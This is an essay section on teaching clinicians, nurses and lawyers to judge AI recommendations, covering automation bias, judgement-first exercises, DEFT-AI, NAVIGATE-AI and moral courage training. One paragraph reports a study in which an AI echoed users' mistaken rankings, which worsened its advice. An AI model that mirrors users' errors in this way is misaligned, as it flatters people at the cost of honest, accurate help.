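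Simulations can also use unplanned errors. In *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, trainees practised handing over a patient from the operating room to intensive care while an AI system listened and wrote the note. The researchers counted 18 errors. In one case, the AI recorded the drug ephedrine when the team had said phenylephrine. In another, the note left out blood loss the team had discussed. The trainees then used the transcripts and notes to discuss their own omissions and the AI's limits.

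These errors were realistic, but the teachers could not choose them. To train moral sensitivity, a teacher might have an actor playing the patient say that she dreads going back on a ventilator, then delete the remark from the AI's summary. Learners who heard the conversation could notice that it was missing. A second group could receive only the summary, which would show them that even careful reading cannot reveal such an omission.

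### Judging before the AI does

Health Education England, then the training body for the English health service, drew on interviews and earlier research to publish guidance on how much confidence clinicians should have in AI. Its *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* names five biases that training should help clinicians recognise, including automation bias, alert fatigue and aversion bias (scepticism about a tool that did well when tested).

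The remaining two biases depend on what the clinician already thinks. Confirmation bias is accepting an output uncritically because it matches her view. Rejection bias is dismissing an output because it contradicts her view, without considering whether the AI has detected something she missed. Dr Parker would rather not treat the small clot. If the system also advised against the drug, she might stop looking for signs that the clot was dangerous. If it recommended the full dose, she might dismiss the recommendation without asking why.

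Health Education England's guidance, last reviewed in April 2023, suggests that clinicians record an opinion before they see the AI's output, then record whether they changed it. A clinician who sees the output first may never fully form her own opinion, so she may not realise that she would have disagreed. Recording first should also reduce confirmation bias, because she has already examined the patient properly. But the guidance warns that showing the output late can make rejection bias worse. Teachers should therefore include cases where the AI is right and the learner is likely to be wrong. Otherwise, they may just train people to defend their first answer. The guidance covers predictions and alerts, not conversations with an LLM.

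Forming a judgement before consulting a chatbot protects a clinician only if she doesn't tell the chatbot what she concluded. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied people who solved a ranking problem with an AI's help. When the AI's responses included users' mistakes, both its advice and the users' final answers got worse. Training in AI literacy and prompting made the AI less likely to copy users' wrong rankings, but did not stop their errors from spreading. The participants were not selected as professionals, but the lesson applies easily to them. A doctor should write her diagnosis on paper and give the chatbot only the clinical findings.

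In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) tried a judgement-first exercise with second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. The students who were weakest without AI improved the most.

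Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. They seem to have known that it had changed their minds, but they could not reliably tell whether the change was for the better. That is a good reason to follow such an exercise with a discussion led by a teacher who knows the answer. The study had no group that skipped the lecture, so it cannot show what the lecture contributed.

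On a ward, a supervisor can do something similar with a method called DEFT-AI, which the New England Journal of Medicine published in August 2025. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI* sets out the steps:

- **Diagnosis:** the supervisor asks for the learner's own reasoning and for the questions she put to the AI.
- **Evidence:** he asks what supports and what opposes her conclusion, and whether she read the sources the AI cited.
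- **Feedback:** he asks where her reasoning differed from the AI's, and which of them was right.
- **Teaching:** he reinforces clinical reasoning and AI skills together.
- **AI recommendation:** he guides her on using AI safely.

AAAAI (2026), the American specialist society for allergy doctors, recommends DEFT-AI against automation bias and "never-skilling", which means never acquiring a skill. The learner thinks out loud, which exposes gaps that a correct final answer would hide. UCSF's *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education*, which announced the journal article, acknowledges one limitation: many learners have more experience with AI than their teachers. A bigger limitation is that DEFT-AI needs a supervisor in the room. Some of the German trainees turned to AI because they had nobody to ask.

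### Ethics cases with an AI recommendation

Most of these lessons train people to find factual errors, but an ethics discussion can use a recommendation that is factually correct. The teacher describes a patient, asks each learner to write down what she would do and why, and only then shows the AI's advice. The group works out whether any objections to the advice are about facts, probabilities or values. For example, learners can imagine that the system predicts perfectly, and anyone who would still object has to defend a moral judgement.

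The wording of a case determines which skill learners practise. If a teacher asks whether the surgeon may operate on the girl with the broken elbow, learners have to notice for themselves that consent is missing. If the teacher asks whether the surgeon has consent, they practise only judgement. Both exercises are useful, but a course that always names the ethical problem in advance gives learners no practice in noticing it, which is the skill AI is most likely to make harder.

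The same exercise would suit lawyers. Under the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, firms should train the lawyers and staff who use AI. The associate whose draft leaves out a precedent could practice researching the overtime claim for half an hour before opening the draft. She would then have a list of precedents to compare it with, which would help her more than looking up every citation in the draft. She could also say whether she thought the deadline argument was fair.

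Under the EU's AI Act, courts that use high-risk systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary training. A judge could practise this oversight by listing everything relevant to a 19-year-old's sentence, then reading an AI-drafted order that treats her age only as a risk factor. If he has listed her youth as a reason she is less to blame, he is more likely to notice that the draft omits this.

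### NAVIGATE-AI for nurses

NAVIGATE-AI, a framework published in October 2026, is meant to give nurses a short list of things to remember at the bedside, when an alert leaves no time for long discussion. Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues (2026, *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*) based it on 14 publications, 11 of them reviews, and then asked 31 nursing and healthcare professionals to rate its seven parts.

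| Part | What the nurse should do | Raters who found it relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate AI outputs critically | Ask whether the output fits her own assessment | 25 of 31 |
| Understand limitations and biases | Complete AI training, and get help with unfamiliar tools | 21 of 31 |
| Recognise ethical and accountability responsibilities | Remain accountable, and document decisions made with AI | 22 of 31 |
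| Safeguard patient safety and human oversight | Override the AI when clinical signs contradict it | 29 of 31 |
| Evaluate the evidence | Check the recommendation against current guidelines | 24 of 31 |
| Apply AI with clinical judgement | Use AI as a second opinion, not a replacement for her assessment | 26 of 31 |
| Integrate AI literacy into practice | Ask whether anyone validated the tool on patients like hers | 23 of 31 |

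The letters of "NAVIGATE-AI" don't help a nurse recall the framework's seven parts, because the parts' initials spell its original name, NURSE-AI. The team changed the name after finding that another 2026 publication had already used it. Some of the advice also belongs elsewhere, since a nurse cannot complete a training course at the bedside.

The instruction to override the AI when clinical signs contradict it is too simple. It would have helped Hart, but one contradictory sign may not justify overriding a reliable system. Most of the list also would not help with the woman who refuses ventilation, because the recommendation fits a clinical assessment of failing lungs and agrees with the guidelines. The list includes patient values only in its explanation of why nurses should apply AI with clinical judgement, not in the corresponding action.

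The raters were lukewarm about the framework. Alqaisi and colleagues scored each part by the share of raters who called it relevant or highly relevant, and had set minimums in advance of 0.78 for each part and 0.90 for the average. The average was 0.78, and four of the seven parts fell below the minimum. The part on ethics and accountability scored 0.71, and only 0.61 among the 18 raters with expertise in AI or nursing informatics. Even so, 25 of the 31 raters thought the framework suitable for use at the point of care. Most of the raters were in Jordan, and because the survey was anonymous, Alqaisi and colleagues could not rule out that some had helped to develop the framework.

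Nobody has yet tested whether nurses can use NAVIGATE-AI on a ward, or whether it improves their decisions. Alqaisi and colleagues say it is not a validated decision rule.

### Trained doctors who were still misled

The most direct evidence about training comes from the trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan consulted ChatGPT after a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes, and the flawed set of recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases.

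In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who received correct advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice included three flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the flawed recommendations caused the whole gap, they lowered scores by about 28 points on each affected case.

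Flawed advice still misled doctors who had 20 hours of training, but it might have harmed untrained doctors' performance even more, so the result does not show that the course failed. The researchers could have tested this by giving the same advice to doctors who had not yet taken the course. They also tested each doctor in only one session, so the trial cannot show whether any benefit of the training fades.

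Training may still help doctors get more out of AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of 60 trained doctors in which those with an LLM scored 71.4% and those without one scored 42.6%. Goh and colleagues found no significant benefit from GPT-4 among doctors they had not trained. The two trials differed in their doctors, cases and software, and neither compared trained doctors with untrained ones, so the contrast is only suggestive.

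Changing how AI advice is displayed may help in ways that a course does not. In the 2026 trial of warnings, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, all 72 doctors already had AI training, so the 7.6-point gain from accuracy ratings and traffic lights was in addition to any benefit from that training. One reason may be that the ratings showed doctors where to look. A course can persuade professionals that checking matters, but it doesn't make checking faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

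Evidence from outside the professions is mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a lesson on AI improved how school students managed their use of an LLM in a science task. It cites a 2025 study in which a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

People can learn to distrust AI without learning when to distrust it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect AI advice less often (3.9% versus 9.0%), but they were no more likely to accept correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the cadets' training, since they differ from the public in many other ways. But it shows that a test of training has to count both how often people accept incorrect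 advice and how often they reject correct advice.

These trials tested whether people could spot a wrong answer, and none measured ethical reasoning. A doctor who gets better at spotting wrong answers may be no better at noticing when a correct answer leaves out what her patient wants.

### A discharge exercise from start to finish

Suppose a nursing school wants to train its students to notice this kind of problem. It invents a patient, an 81-year-old woman recovering from pneumonia. Her temperature and oxygen are normal, and the AI system predicts a low risk of readmission and recommends discharge today. The system has used her vital signs, blood tests and past admissions correctly, but it has no information about her home. She lives up two flights of stairs, and the daughter who cooks for her and helps her wash went into hospital two days ago. A night nurse recorded this in one line of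 the notes.

The student first has fifteen minutes to read the notes and talk to an actor playing the patient. If asked how she will manage at home, the patient says that she'll be fine and wants her own bed. The student then writes down a plan, her reasons and how confident she is before seeing the AI's recommendation. After seeing it, the student makes a final decision and records whether she changed her plan and why.

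Keeping the woman in hospital goes against her wishes and takes a bed that somebody else may need, but sending her home alone could lead to a fall. A good student might arrange a carer and delay discharge until the next day, or explain the risk and let her choose. The teacher then uses the DEFT-AI steps to question the student, and the group discusses how much risk a competent patient may accept.

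The school should score noticing, judging and deciding separately. One student may never discover that the daughter is away. Another may discover it but not connect it with the discharge. A third may make the connection and still sign the form because the AI recommended it. The last failure resembles that of the dermatologists who gave up correct answers when an LLM contradicted them.

The exercise also needs a second version in which the daughter is at home and discharge today is reasonable. Suppose that before the course, 60% of students object to discharge in the first version and 20% in the second. After the course, 80% object in the first and 45% in the second. More students now catch the bad recommendation, but the difference between the versions has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 35, so students have become more suspicious of the AI and slightly worse at telling when it is wrong.

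The school could find out whether the course caused any improvement by randomly assigning students to take it now or next term, then testing both groups on cases they have not seen. Another test six months later, perhaps about a man whose disabled wife depends on him, would show whether the students still ask about home life without a reminder.

Even a well-run version would have limitations. Students who know that the class is about AI will look for a hidden problem, so the school should hide the case among ordinary ones. On most wards, clinicians rarely have fifteen quiet minutes with one patient. A student also loses nothing by objecting in a classroom, so teachers could not use her score to predict whether she would object if a manager were waiting for the bed.

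## Can moral courage be taught?

Teachers have sensible methods for training professionals to object despite personal risk. Most involve rehearsing the objection, but the evidence that they work is mixed. In simulations without AI recommendations, one kind of training helped junior doctors speak up, while a workshop for experienced anaesthesiologists made no detectable difference.

### Asking people how brave they are

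Researchers usually measure moral courage with a questionnaire. On the Nurses' Moral Courage Scale, nurses rate how well each of 21 statements describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very well). The statements fall into four parts: compassion and presence, moral responsibility, moral integrity, and commitment to good care. *Professional competency and moral courage among staff nurses* describes one statement about keeping to professional ethics even if colleagues would bully the nurse for it, and another about raising evident gaps in a colleague's competence. *Validation of the Dutch-language version of Nurses' Moral Courage Scale* explains that nurses also rate how often they act with moral courage, from 0 (never) to 10 (always). *Moral courage of palliative care nurses and affecting factors* reports that the four-part structure did not hold up in a Turkish version. Scores for the separate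 parts may therefore not mean the same thing everywhere.

The Moral Courage Scale for Physicians has nine statements, which doctors rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The total runs from 0 to 100:

score = (average rating − 1) × 100 / 6.

Borracci, Ciambrone and Alvarez Gallesio (2020), in *Correlations between moral courage scores and social desirability scores among medical residents*, gave a moral courage questionnaire to 87 doctors in training at a hospital in Buenos Aires. The doctors agreed most strongly that they were determined to do the right thing for their patients (average 6.49). They agreed least that they did what was right even at risk to themselves, such as legal risk or harm to their reputation (average 4.16).

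The second statement is much closer to moral courage, but only two of the nine statements mention risk or opposition. A doctor who gave herself 7 on the other seven and 1 on those two would average 5.67, for a score of 78. The Buenos Aires averages give a typical score of about 76, so she would rank as slightly braver than her colleagues even though she strongly denied that she does the right thing under pressure.

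Borracci and colleagues also tested whether doctors were giving answers that made them look good. A measure of that tendency explained only 3% of the differences in scores, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, a doctor can answer sincerely and be wrong about what she would do, and the researchers call for studies of observed behaviour.

High scores also make it harder to test a course. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Translation and Validation of the Chinese Version of Moral Courage Scale*, surveyed 425 physicians, who rated themselves so highly that the researchers noted a ceiling tendency. Of these physicians, 411 said they would always uphold their moral beliefs throughout their careers. A course can hardly raise scores that are already near the top, even if it changes what people do.

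### Rehearsing before the conversation

Ethics courses often concentrate on working out the right thing to do, whereas Giving Voice to Values teaches people how to act on a judgement they have already made. The method was developed for business students and has since spread to other fields. Its creator, Mary Gentile, had come to wonder whether some business ethics teaching was just "checking the ethics box".

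The learner decides whom to approach, what to say and which reasons are likely to persuade that person. She also prepares for the replies she expects, such as "this isn't your responsibility". Then she practises out loud, which the Darden School of Business's *Giving Voice to Values* compares to an athlete's training. Classmates give her feedback and coaching, as Ethics Unwrapped's *Reasons & Rationalizations* describes.

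A good script can be useful even if it fails to persuade the person in charge. According to a reading from the Giving Voice to Values curriculum, a script may strengthen the resolve of others who privately agree. Hart's objection also mattered because a physician overheard it.

In an interview for William & Mary's *Giving Voices to Values*, Gentile said the method was starting to reach law schools. A newsletter from UVA Darden School of Business mentions the method's use in a medical school's leadership course in 2025. These examples show that teachers like it, but published tests of whether it makes people speak up more at work are hard to find.

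CODE, a memory aid for nurses, pays more attention to fear. Lachman, in *Strategies Necessary for Moral Courage*, explains the letters:

- **Courage** is the willingness to overcome fear and stand up for one's values.
- **Obligations** are what the nurse owes her patient under the profession's code of ethics. If talking to the person responsible does not solve the problem, she has to take it to an administrator, and then higher if necessary.
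- **Danger management** means handling her fear and her reluctance to take risks.
- **Expression and action** means using assertiveness and negotiation to do something about the problem.

One technique for managing fear is for a nurse to ask herself what she would do if the feared event happened. If she expects a reprimand, she might plan to write down her reasons that evening and ask her union representative to come to the meeting. Lachman also suggests a quick walk outside or talking to a trusted friend, which could help before a difficult meeting but not while a charge nurse is waiting for an answer.

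The technique works best when the fear is exaggerated. If the hospital does punish nurses who object, her fear is justified, and a realistic plan may not reduce it.

### One objection on a ward and one in a law firm

Suppose a nurse faces the discharge case on a real ward. She has found out about the patient's daughter, but the charge nurse wants to free the bed. Suppose also that the associate in the overtime case has confirmed that the AI-drafted motion omits the binding precedent against the client. Both have decided what should happen, and they can prepare what to say in the same way.

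| Step | Nurse to charge nurse | Associate to partner |
|---|---|---|
| Say what is missing | "The system doesn't know that her daughter went into hospital two days ago. She does the cooking and helps her wash." | "The draft leaves out a binding case. It allows late claims when the employer misled the worker about the deadline." |
| Say why it matters | "She'd be alone up two flights of stairs, and she could fall." | "The court could throw out her claim without knowing about the case that helps her." |
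| Ask for something specific | "Can we keep her until tomorrow and arrange a carer? If she still wants to leave today, I'd like to explain the risk first." | "Can I add the case tonight, with our best argument for why it shouldn't decide this one?" |
| Answer the likely reply | If told that she is low-risk: "That's her risk of readmission, based on her tests and history. It doesn't cover how she'll manage alone." | If told that the other side hasn't cited it: "That's exactly when we have to disclose it." |
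| Say what happens if the answer is no | "I can't sign her discharge like this. I'm calling the physician." | "I can't sign the motion without it. I'm going to ask the firm's ethics counsel." |

The nurse should hear the answer before taking the last step. If a neighbour has agreed to stay with the woman, the nurse's objection is much weaker. The partner may also have a good reason for leaving out the precedent. Rehearsal can turn courage into stubbornness, because someone with an answer ready for every reply may stop listening.

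The associate's script is easier to write because she can cite a professional rule. The nurse has to defend a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and a reasonable charge nurse might disagree with it.

### A doctor who would not stop

Simulations can test whether people speak up when a senior colleague insists on the wrong course. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021) observed 59 Canadian students training as respiratory therapists or paramedics. Each student assisted an actor playing a senior doctor, who was trying to put a breathing tube into a mannequin. As the patient's oxygen level fell, the doctor kept trying and brushed off the student's suggestions, usually adding that he was ultimately responsible for what happened.

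The researchers looked for a direct challenge, such as telling the doctor to stop. Thirty-eight students (64%) made one. The other 21 asked questions, made suggestions and read out the oxygen level. One of them said the tube looked the wrong way round but went no further. The researchers concluded from the videos that every student had realised the patient was in danger, so the 21 seem to have made the right judgement but failed to act on it.

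A rehearsed answer to the doctor's claim of responsibility might have helped some of the students who stayed silent. Several students who did challenge him used that claim to argue against him, including one who said, "we're all responsible for the patient's condition."

All the students had practised speaking up in a class about three weeks earlier. There was no comparison group that had skipped the class, so nobody can tell how many would have challenged the doctor without it. A week before the simulation, the researchers also asked randomly chosen students to write about how obedience could cause a medical error and what they would do to prevent it. The others wrote about something neutral, such as a holiday. The writing exercise had no effect.

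Among the respiratory therapy students, 17 of 20 challenged the doctor when a distressed relative, played by another actor, was present, compared with 6 of 20 when she was absent. The researchers had expected her to distract the students and make a challenge less likely, but her distress may have made the danger harder to ignore. The paramedic students showed no significant difference.

The patient's presence can also keep staff quiet. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* describes a simulation in which the leader made poor decisions. Junior team members who hinted or stayed silent mostly said they did so because the patient was awake. A hint may protect a frightened patient and still get the leader to change course, so it is not always a failure of courage. In Violato's study, however, the doctor ignored hints, so the students needed to say something stronger.

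### Does speaking-up training work?

*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) provides the best test of a short course. The researchers randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthesiologists in Boston to take a 50-minute workshop either before or after a simulation. In the simulation, each had reason to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist. Those who had already taken the workshop did not speak up significantly more in any of the three situations.

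With about 35 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But the timing favoured the workshop, because participants did the simulation during the same course, before they had much time to forget what they had been taught.

Afterwards, the anaesthesiologists most often said they had been held back by uncertainty about the problem, along with respect for the other person's experience and fear of repercussions. Being certain of the consequences or getting a second opinion helped. Uncertainty could be a particular obstacle with AI, because a nurse may be unable to find out why an alert fired, and assertiveness training would not give her that information.

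Pian-Smith, Simon and Minehart had a better result with training that improved how residents spoke up to other physicians in simulated obstetric cases. One guess is that residents had more to learn than practising specialists, but the studies also differed in other ways. Violato and colleagues describe the wider record of such training as inconsistent.

These studies all took place in simulators, so none shows that training changed what people did at work months later. Akbari, Mirshahi and colleagues (2025) are trying to fill this gap with a randomised trial with nursing students, but their paper, *Investigating the Impact of Scenario‐Based Moral Concepts Training*, gives only the plan. Yılmaz, Özbek Güven and İnceoğlu (2025), in *Cross-cultural adaptation, reliability, and validity of the Turkish version of moral courage*, say there is little evidence that case studies and role play develop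 courage in doctors, partly because courage is so hard to measure.

### Teaching nurses to challenge an algorithm

In these experiments, people had to challenge a colleague, with no AI recommendation involved. An AI recommendation could make objecting harder, because the senior person can point to the screen as well as to her own experience. It could also make objecting easier, because a nurse can criticise the software without saying that her superior is wrong. We can't tell from simulations without AI which effect is stronger.

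Nursing schools have published little on the subject. *From Academic Integrity to Professional Formation in Generative AI–Supported Nursing Education*, the October 2026 review, covered 119 papers from 2022 to early 2026. Of these, 100 dealt mainly with AI as a writing tool and a threat to academic honesty. Only six explicitly discussed a nurse's responsibility to question, challenge or override an algorithm for a patient's sake, and few described how to teach the courage this takes.

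The review probably understates what exists. It excluded papers that were only about other kinds of AI, such as predictive analytics, which would include most sepsis alerts, so it could have missed a paper on teaching nurses to challenge those alerts. Teachers may also cover the subject without publishing anything about it. The review's suggestions are sensible, especially simulations in which an algorithm fails and students practise defending their own clinical judgement.

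### When a call for courage blames the wrong person

A nurse's moral courage may depend partly on their manager. *Nurses' perceived authentic leadership and moral courage* (2026) surveyed 211 hospital nurses in South Korea. Nurses rated their own moral courage higher if they saw their unit manager as an authentic leader, roughly someone who is open and acts on their stated values. Psychological safety accounted for part of this link. Charge nurses and nurses who had received ethics education in the past year also reported higher moral courage.

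The study does not show that better managers or ethics classes make nurses braver. It measured everything at one time, and nurses who speak up easily may also see their teams as safer. The Romanian survey's results seem to conflict with the study's, but the survey measured nurses' intention to override AI, not their courage.

If working conditions matter this much, courage training could put the burden on the wrong person. In *Must We Be Courageous?*, Hamric, Arras and Mohrmann argue that calls for courage can endorse an oppressive status quo and distract from the real problem. They describe an article about a nurse who hesitated to ask a physician for more sedation for an agitated patient because she feared retaliation. The article treated her hesitation as a lack of courage. A hospital that accepts this view may send the nurse for training without addressing the physician's behaviour.

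The same could easily happen with AI. If a hospital buys an unreliable alert, discourages overrides and then teaches nurses to be brave, it makes each nurse responsible for a fault she did not create, and she bears the risk each time she corrects it. The teaching may also fail in practice. In the Boston experiment, the workshop alone did not get even experienced specialists to speak up more.

Oakley (2015), in *Practitioner Courage and Ethical Health Care Environments*, accepts much of this criticism. He agrees that relying only on staff courage to expose unethical practices would be misguided, but thinks encouraging courage is still legitimate. The best reason to encourage it is that protections have no effect until somebody uses them.

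APSF (2013), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, describes a nurse who questioned an inappropriate chemotherapy order. The oncologist rebuffed her. She asked the department chair for advice, and the chair told the oncologist to use the correct protocol. The oncologist then berated the nurse. The chair backed her and reprimanded him, and he later apologised. The chair was willing to protect both the patient and the nurse, but could do so only because the nurse spoke up a second time.

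In *Must We be Morally Courageous in Patient Care*, Hamric (2015) distinguishes requisite courage from heroic courage. One reasonable way to apply this distinction is to expect a nurse to risk an awkward conversation but not her job. A hospital can fairly train her for the conversation if it also deals with the threat to her job.

The training should include the charge nurse too. *Maybe I'm not that approachable* describes a simulation designed to get team leaders to reflect on their own part in whether others speak up. A charge nurse could practise her side of the discharge conversation by asking what the system has missed before she repeats that the patient is low-risk.
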